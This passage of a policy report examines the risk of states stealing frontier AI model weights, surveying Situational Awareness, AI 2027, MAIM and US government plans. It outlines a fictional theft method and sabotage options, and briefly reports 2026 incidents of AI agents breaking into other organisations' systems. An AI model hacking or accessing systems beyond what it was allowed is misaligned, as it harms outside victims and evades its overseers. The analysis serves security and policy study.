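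The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by states or anyone else up to December 2025. RAND's cases of leaked models are consistent with this finding if they count as leaks rather than thefts. The report also mentioned other security failures, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email. In autumn 2026, Alper still wrote of few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights in a French-language Reuters article, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

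This is not very reassuring, because a theft may never become public. The developer may not notice it, or may keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did about the 2023 intrusion, and California law would not always require a report.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model. Suppose also that developers would notice half of such thefts, and that half of those would become public. A theft would then have a 75 percent chance of staying secret, and the chance that one has happened, given that nobody has reported it, is:

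(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16

The lack of publicly known thefts lowers the estimate only from 20 to 16 percent. If nine in ten thefts became public, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent. The inputs are illustrative, but they show how much the conclusion depends on whether companies detect and report thefts.

The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, suggest that outsiders depend heavily on AI developers for information. The Next Web notes that the developers disclosed every incident it describes and that no regulator caught any of them. Mowshowitz, in *What Also Happened*, accuses OpenAI of disclosing its incidents slowly and burying them in Friday afternoon announcements. He accepts that there were too many to sort through quickly and that OpenAI leaves some decisions about disclosure to the organisations affected. These organisations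 could at least see signs of an attack on their own systems, but a theft of model weights might leave no outside victim to report it.

Governments may also know more than they publish. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which has a classified annex, concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

Some evidence points against a large theft. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that already had a model's weights would have much less need to collect its answers. Chinese open-weight models also trail the best American ones by several months. This makes it less likely that Chinese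 AI companies have the newest American weights, but an intelligence service could have stolen a model and kept it for its own hackers and analysts.

### What a company can safely disclose

Companies have good reasons to keep some facts secret. A list of unfixed security flaws or the names of staff who can approve access to the weights would directly help a thief. A company that finds an intruder may want to watch them before revealing that it knows. It may also stay silent because it fears losing customers or being sued, but silence for those reasons does not protect the weights.

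A developer can explain how a defence works without revealing the details an attacker needs. Thiergart and colleagues publish the design of their weight enclaves, including the number of encryption devices on links between sites, but leave each company to set its own limit on outgoing data. An attacker who reads the standard learns that a limit exists, but not how long a theft would take at a particular laboratory.

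A company gives away even less by saying which attackers it cannot stop. A leading intelligence service can test a laboratory's defences for itself, and RAND published its view in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Admitting that crime syndicates could get in is riskier, because it might attract a gang that had assumed otherwise. A company could therefore admit that it can't stop a determined state and say nothing about how it would fare against criminals. Anthropic has already made that admission about states, and no harm from it has come to light.

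Publishing security levels could also make laboratories more secure. Nevo argues that companies underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and because the spending can put them behind their competitors. A company also gets little credit for this spending if nobody knows that it is better protected than others. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a certain level with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. The government would need to know each company's level to do this, but a confidential inspection might be enough.

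Members of Congress have begun to ask AI companies how they protect their models. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they wanted answers to nine questions by 20 May, including how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights. In the autumn Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked five companies about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. According to Alper, he warned that the theft of an advanced model could wipe out America's lead.

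A full answer to Khanna would contain details that belong in a confidential briefing. But the senators also asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). A company could answer that question publicly without describing any of its defences.

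## Plans by governments and independent authors

Several authors outside the laboratories have said publicly that they think American companies could not stop China from stealing their models, and some of them build their plans around that weakness. The US government asks companies about theft but says little about stolen weights in its own plans.

### Security as a condition of the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out his plan in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, by around 2027. He wanted the United States to build it well before China, and argued that all the money and talent the country put into AI would be wasted if China could copy the finished model. He therefore called tightening security "maybe even the single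 most important thing we need to do today".

He did not think that stealing GPT-4 would have helped China much. He feared the theft of a model that could do AI research, just as such models were about to speed up their own development. China could then start the same process from the same point, however far behind it had been, and the American lead would vanish. Like Amodei, he wanted a lead of a year or two so that the leader could spend perhaps six months on safety. With a lead of only a month or two, he expected a race with no room for caution.

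Aschenbrenner considered protecting research ideas even more urgent. He estimated that the laboratories' secret methods could become worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, whereas export controls raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold. On those figures, a country that restricts chip exports but leaves its research ideas unprotected gives its rivals a larger advantage than the controls take away. Chhabra instead prioritized chips, later telling the Senate that they were the most significant controllable factor.

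Aschenbrenner predicted that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and the public evidence does not show whether he was right. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, but distillation, smuggled chips and China's own research could also explain this.

He wrote that the laboratories' security at the time could barely keep out amateurs using hacking tools made by others. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and some talked about their work at parties in San Francisco.

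Aschenbrenner's firmest evidence comes from Google. He reads Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework as an admission that the company was at level 0 on its own security scale of 0 to 4. He also cites the indictment of Linwei Ding, who avoided immediate detection by pasting Google's files into Apple's Notes app and saving them as PDFs. Other parts of the essay depend on rumour. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that China gets "nightly downloads" of American AI research, but Andreessen presented this as his own assumption.

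*Situational Awareness* proposes something close to a government project to prevent theft. A security expert estimated that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority, and that only a government effort could bring its chances below 10 percent. Aschenbrenner wanted measures similar to those RAND recommends for SL5, both for training models and for running them. Researchers would also need security clearances, and the National Security Agency would regularly attack the systems to test them.

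He thought these measures could be phased in. In his view, China's leaders had probably not yet grasped how important AGI would be, so American security only had to stay ahead of the effort China was actually making. Companies could begin with ordinary precautions. He pointed to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

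Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, and four co-authors imagined a theft in detail in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent:

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's security | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | SL2 | OpenBrain's model Agent-1 speeds up its work on algorithms by 50 percent |
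| Mid-2026 | SL3 | China, about six months behind and with 12 percent of the world's AI compute, plans to steal a model |
| January 2027 | SL3 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2, which can triple the pace of its research, for internal use |
| February 2027 | SL3 | China steals Agent-2 |

The thieves get in with the credentials of an insider, who may be helping willingly, under threat or without knowing it. They extract encryption keys from the servers and copy about 4 percent of the model from each of some 25 machines. Copying the whole file, about three terabytes, takes them under two hours. It would take five weeks at one megabyte per second, the illustrative limit used earlier for an SL5 enclave.

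OpenBrain's monitoring software detects the transfer but does not stop it. China then trails by only two or three months for the rest of 2027, close to the two months assumed in the earlier calculation. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has isolated its main data centre. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

In AI 2027, China's leaders think they may have only one chance to steal a model from OpenBrain, because the company will notice and improve its security. They have to choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for a better model. A real intelligence service might reason the same way, so the lack of known thefts could be partly because such services are waiting.

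In *Security Forecast* (2025), Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's co-authors, explains its security levels. He counts a company as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating that attacker's attempt to steal the weights in under two months. This is less reassuring against repeated attempts, because if each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one of 14 would probably succeed.

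In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at these companies could use the weights in their daily research. He thought Google might be at level 3. He also assumed that about 0.5 percent of the staff with access to the leading American company's secrets were leaking them to China, basing this figure on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project.

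If each employee independently had a 0.5 percent chance of being a spy, a company with 1,000 employees would have less than a 1 percent chance of having no spies. With 100 employees, the chance would be 61 percent. Giving fewer employees access is therefore one of the most useful things a company can do, though Dean expects American companies to do it only in 2027, once AI has taken over much of the research.

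In Dean's forecast, a top-priority government effort takes about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5. This is much faster than RAND's estimate of five years for developing the necessary measures, partly because the defenders have AI systems with superhuman security skills. But in the story the government steps in because of the theft, so most of those 12 months come after China has caught up.

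Dean also reports anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. The respondents largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030 and that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. Workshop attendees may be more worried than the rest of their profession.

A July 2025 note in *AI 2027* moved its authors' median date for AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding to a year and a half later. In November they added that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians had been somewhat later even when they published. In December they corrected a graph of the forecast. These notes do not concern the theft. A later date would give laboratories more time to improve their security and spies more time to prepare.

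### When a lead invites sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a decisive lead would be dangerous to hold even if nobody stole the models. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, at the time. They expect a state to fear for its survival if a rival comes close to superintelligence, whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI.

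Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state threatened by a rival's AI project to try to sabotage it. The state could secretly degrade a training run or, at the extreme, attack a data centre with missiles. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

In Anthropic's plan, a longer lead gives democracies more time and more influence, but under MAIM a lead is useful only until a rival believes it is about to become permanent. After that, every extra month makes an attack more likely. A lead of 12 to 24 months in the kind of AI Amodei expects could easily look permanent to Beijing.

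The executive summary of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes the potential thieves as "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. The paper wants governments to keep model weights from these groups. It treats espionage between great powers as part of deterrence, because a state has to find a dangerous project before it can deter it. It also recommends giving rivals some view into data centres.

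SL5 security would keep out spies who wanted to copy the model, but also spies who only wanted to know how advanced it was. It would also block covert digital sabotage, which might leave a frightened rival with only violent options. A rival that had stolen the model would have less reason to attack, though a country that wanted a lead could hardly welcome stability achieved through theft.

The main objection is that the threat of sabotage may not work. A rival would have to recognise in time that a project had become dangerous and then be able to stop it. AI progress has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear test, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining the thresholds for escalation among their "wicked problems". In *AI 2027*, the American cyberattacks fail against a well-protected data centre. A state that misjudged the moment could also start a war over a project that was no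 threat.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as three claims leading to two conclusions, making it easier to see where the argument might fail. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. It seems plausible that a state would want to intervene, but this does not show that it could. If sabotage works, protecting the weights will not be enough to protect a lead. Otherwise, a lead keeps its value and theft remains one of the main threats to it.

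### What Washington has asked for

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent in their proposals. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy, has one recommendation on protecting AI developers. It recommends that defence, homeland security and intelligence officials, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, help companies "actively protect AI innovations" from hackers, insiders and other threats.

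The recommendation does not mention model weights, name a state or set a level of protection. The plan discusses access to weights only where it encourages developers to release them openly. Yet it is clearly a lead strategy, since it says that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Its proposals for new chip controls, location checks on chips and faster approval of power stations and data centres are far more detailed than the recommendation.

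The White House wanted much stronger security for the government's own systems. The plan calls for data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies that are "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5. The stated reason is that these centres will handle the government's most sensitive data. But private companies would supply most of the models these centres run, and a thief could steal a model from the company instead. The technical standards the plan proposes for these centres could help protect those companies too, if the government asked them to adopt the standards.

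LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed the plan's emphasis on security at the laboratories and cited Aschenbrenner on why it was needed. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, objected that Washington was celebrating light regulation while Chinese spies were very likely targeting the laboratories. The plan's text supports Arnold more, since it makes only one recommendation on laboratory security and sets no deadline for it.

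The White House addressed distillation in an April 2026 memo, NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the administration will share intelligence about large distillation campaigns with companies, help companies coordinate with one another, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Defense One (2026) notes that the memo names no companies.

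The White House offered help against distillation that is much like the help outside authors want against the theft of weights. The word "theft" can hide the difference between the two. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the day before the memo came out, uses the word to mean distillation. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the culprits and would then allow it to impose sanctions.

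Lawfare doubts that the memo will frighten Chinese laboratories. Just Security is more hopeful but accepts that America's record of stopping Chinese intellectual property theft is disappointing. It adds that companies hesitate to share warnings about attackers because they fear breaking competition law, and that the government could easily reassure them by issuing guidance. The article suggests that this guidance also cover other security risks, which would help against ordinary break-ins too.

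In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, it calls for protecting frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries. The article also describes the danger as Chinese distillation, so this may not be an admission that states could steal the weights.

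The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, deals with a different danger. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the president. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers:

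- Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent outsider checks it as well.
- A committee of independent directors oversees the results.

Neither the quoted passages nor the account in Business Standard's *US AI accord* mentions the theft of model weights. The companies promise that their models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". After the summer's incidents, the signatories worried more about models breaking into other organisations than about spies breaking into laboratories. But they agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could add weight security later and have the outside auditors check it.

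### Government help and its price

Proposals for government help range from advice to something close to a state project. The Cipher Brief article on unreleased models, at the modest end, recommends classified briefings on threats, voluntary guidelines like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and a lead agency for the security of AI and advanced computing. It also says officials should know what the companies' unreleased models can do, because otherwise Chinese hackers might understand the best American AI better than the American government does.

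Like the article, the Action Plan proposes a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security. But its centre would serve critical infrastructure in general, such as power and water companies that use AI, rather than AI developers specifically.

Arnold, a political scientist who has written about excessive government secrecy, wants protection in three tiers:

| Risk of the model | Protection |
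|---|---|
| Low | No regulation beyond minimal disclosure |
| Intermediate | Safety tests, compulsory transparency, and state-enforced secrecy for weights and new methods |
| High | Data centres audited by the government, models classified as state secrets, and vetting and training of staff |

A task force of laboratory executives, independent scientists and security officials would assign each model to a tier. Arnold's criteria include the ability to plan strategically and to make decisions without people. As with Google's thresholds, a model could be ahead of every Chinese model and still miss the top tier, though state-enforced secrecy would already protect its weights in the middle tier. As a first step, he supports a bill that would have the National Security Agency write a security handbook for advanced AI.

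Arnold bases much of his alarm on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. It described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and a way to infer a small model's architecture from its hardware's power use. He also writes that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to model weights. That goes further than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found no confirmed theft.

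Advocates of light regulation reply that companies already have good reasons to protect their models, and that export controls will slow China down while America innovates. Nevo answers the first point by arguing that companies underinvest in security. Cost is a harder problem, because SL5 data centres might require tens of billions of dollars. Arnold would treat the spending as a joint investment, so taxpayers would pay part of it.

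*Situational Awareness* gives a fuller answer to the objection that security slows research. Aschenbrenner accepts that measures that slow a laboratory by 10 percent might hurt it against American competitors. But he argues that if every laboratory adopted them, the country would keep the advantage it built at 90 percent speed instead of losing all of it to theft. He adds that tightening security gradually would hurt less than tightening it suddenly just before superintelligence.

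His comparison assumes that everything leaks without strict security and nothing leaks with it, but the case for strict security does not need such an extreme assumption. In the earlier example, which used the same 10 percent slowdown, a modest cut in the chance of theft justified strict security for a leader far ahead. A leader with a short lead needed a larger cut, so the objection is stronger when leads are short.

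The advocates answer the objection about state control least well. A government that guards the models can also decide who uses them and for what. According to The Next Web, NSPM-11 requires a company to get the government's approval before disabling or changing an AI system that American forces depend on. Classifying models as secrets would also make it harder for outside researchers to check whether they are safe. Amodei fears that democracies might use powerful AI the way their autocratic rivals do, and a government that alone controlled the best models would have more opportunity to do so.

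The government might also fail to keep the models secure. Aschenbrenner's list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect, but argues that only a state can vet staff thoroughly, threaten leakers with prison and draw on an intelligence agency's knowledge of attackers.

In *AI 2027*, technology industry advisers warn the president that nationalising OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He settles for stricter security terms in a defence contract, and China steals the model the same month. The story supports acting earlier, but not necessarily by nationalising the company, since the government could have imposed the same contract terms a year before.

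### Why outside authors are franker

The five questions show a clear divide between the independent authors and the government:

| Text | Names theft of weights | Names states as thieves | Says how good protection is | Says whether a company can manage alone | Says what a theft would do to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | Yes | Yes: China, North Korea and others | Yes: barely enough to stop amateurs | Yes: it needs the government | Yes: the lead would vanish |
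| *AI 2027* and its security forecast, 2025 | Yes | Yes: China | Yes: SL2, perhaps SL3 at Google | Yes: SL5 will probably need government help | Yes: China closes most of the gap |
| Executive summary by Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Only small pariah states, as "rogue actors" | No | In part: states must make security a priority | No, but rivals may sabotage a leader |
| Article by Arnold, 2025 | Yes | Yes: China and Russia | Yes: like "swiss cheese" | Yes: it needs the government | Yes: China could gain a monopoly on global power |
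| AI Action Plan, July 2025, as copied by AGORA | No | No | No | In part: the government should help | No |
| White House accord, September 2026, as quoted by The Western Journal | No | No | No | No | No |

Independent authors have less to lose by being frank than AI companies do. OpenAI would alarm customers and investors if it announced that it could barely stop amateurs from stealing its models. Aschenbrenner had no customers to reassure or servers to defend. He also risked little by being wrong, since the laboratories could refute him only by revealing details of their security.

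Aschenbrenner and Arnold both want the state to take a much larger part in AI, and the case for that is strongest if companies cannot protect themselves. This is a reason to treat their descriptions of lax security with care, although Anthropic's admission supports their main point about states.

Independence is also a matter of degree. Wang's company sold its services to AI developers, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says the least about the state of those developers' security of the four independent texts in the table. That may also be because its executive summary is short and its strategy depends less on keeping a lead than the others do.

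The government has no AI customers to lose, so it must have other reasons for saying so little about theft. It may know of thefts or weaknesses that it cannot discuss without revealing its sources, or it may prefer to warn companies in private. The Action Plan also served the administration's political goal of removing rules on AI companies. Stating publicly that these companies could not protect a vital national asset would have been an argument for new rules.
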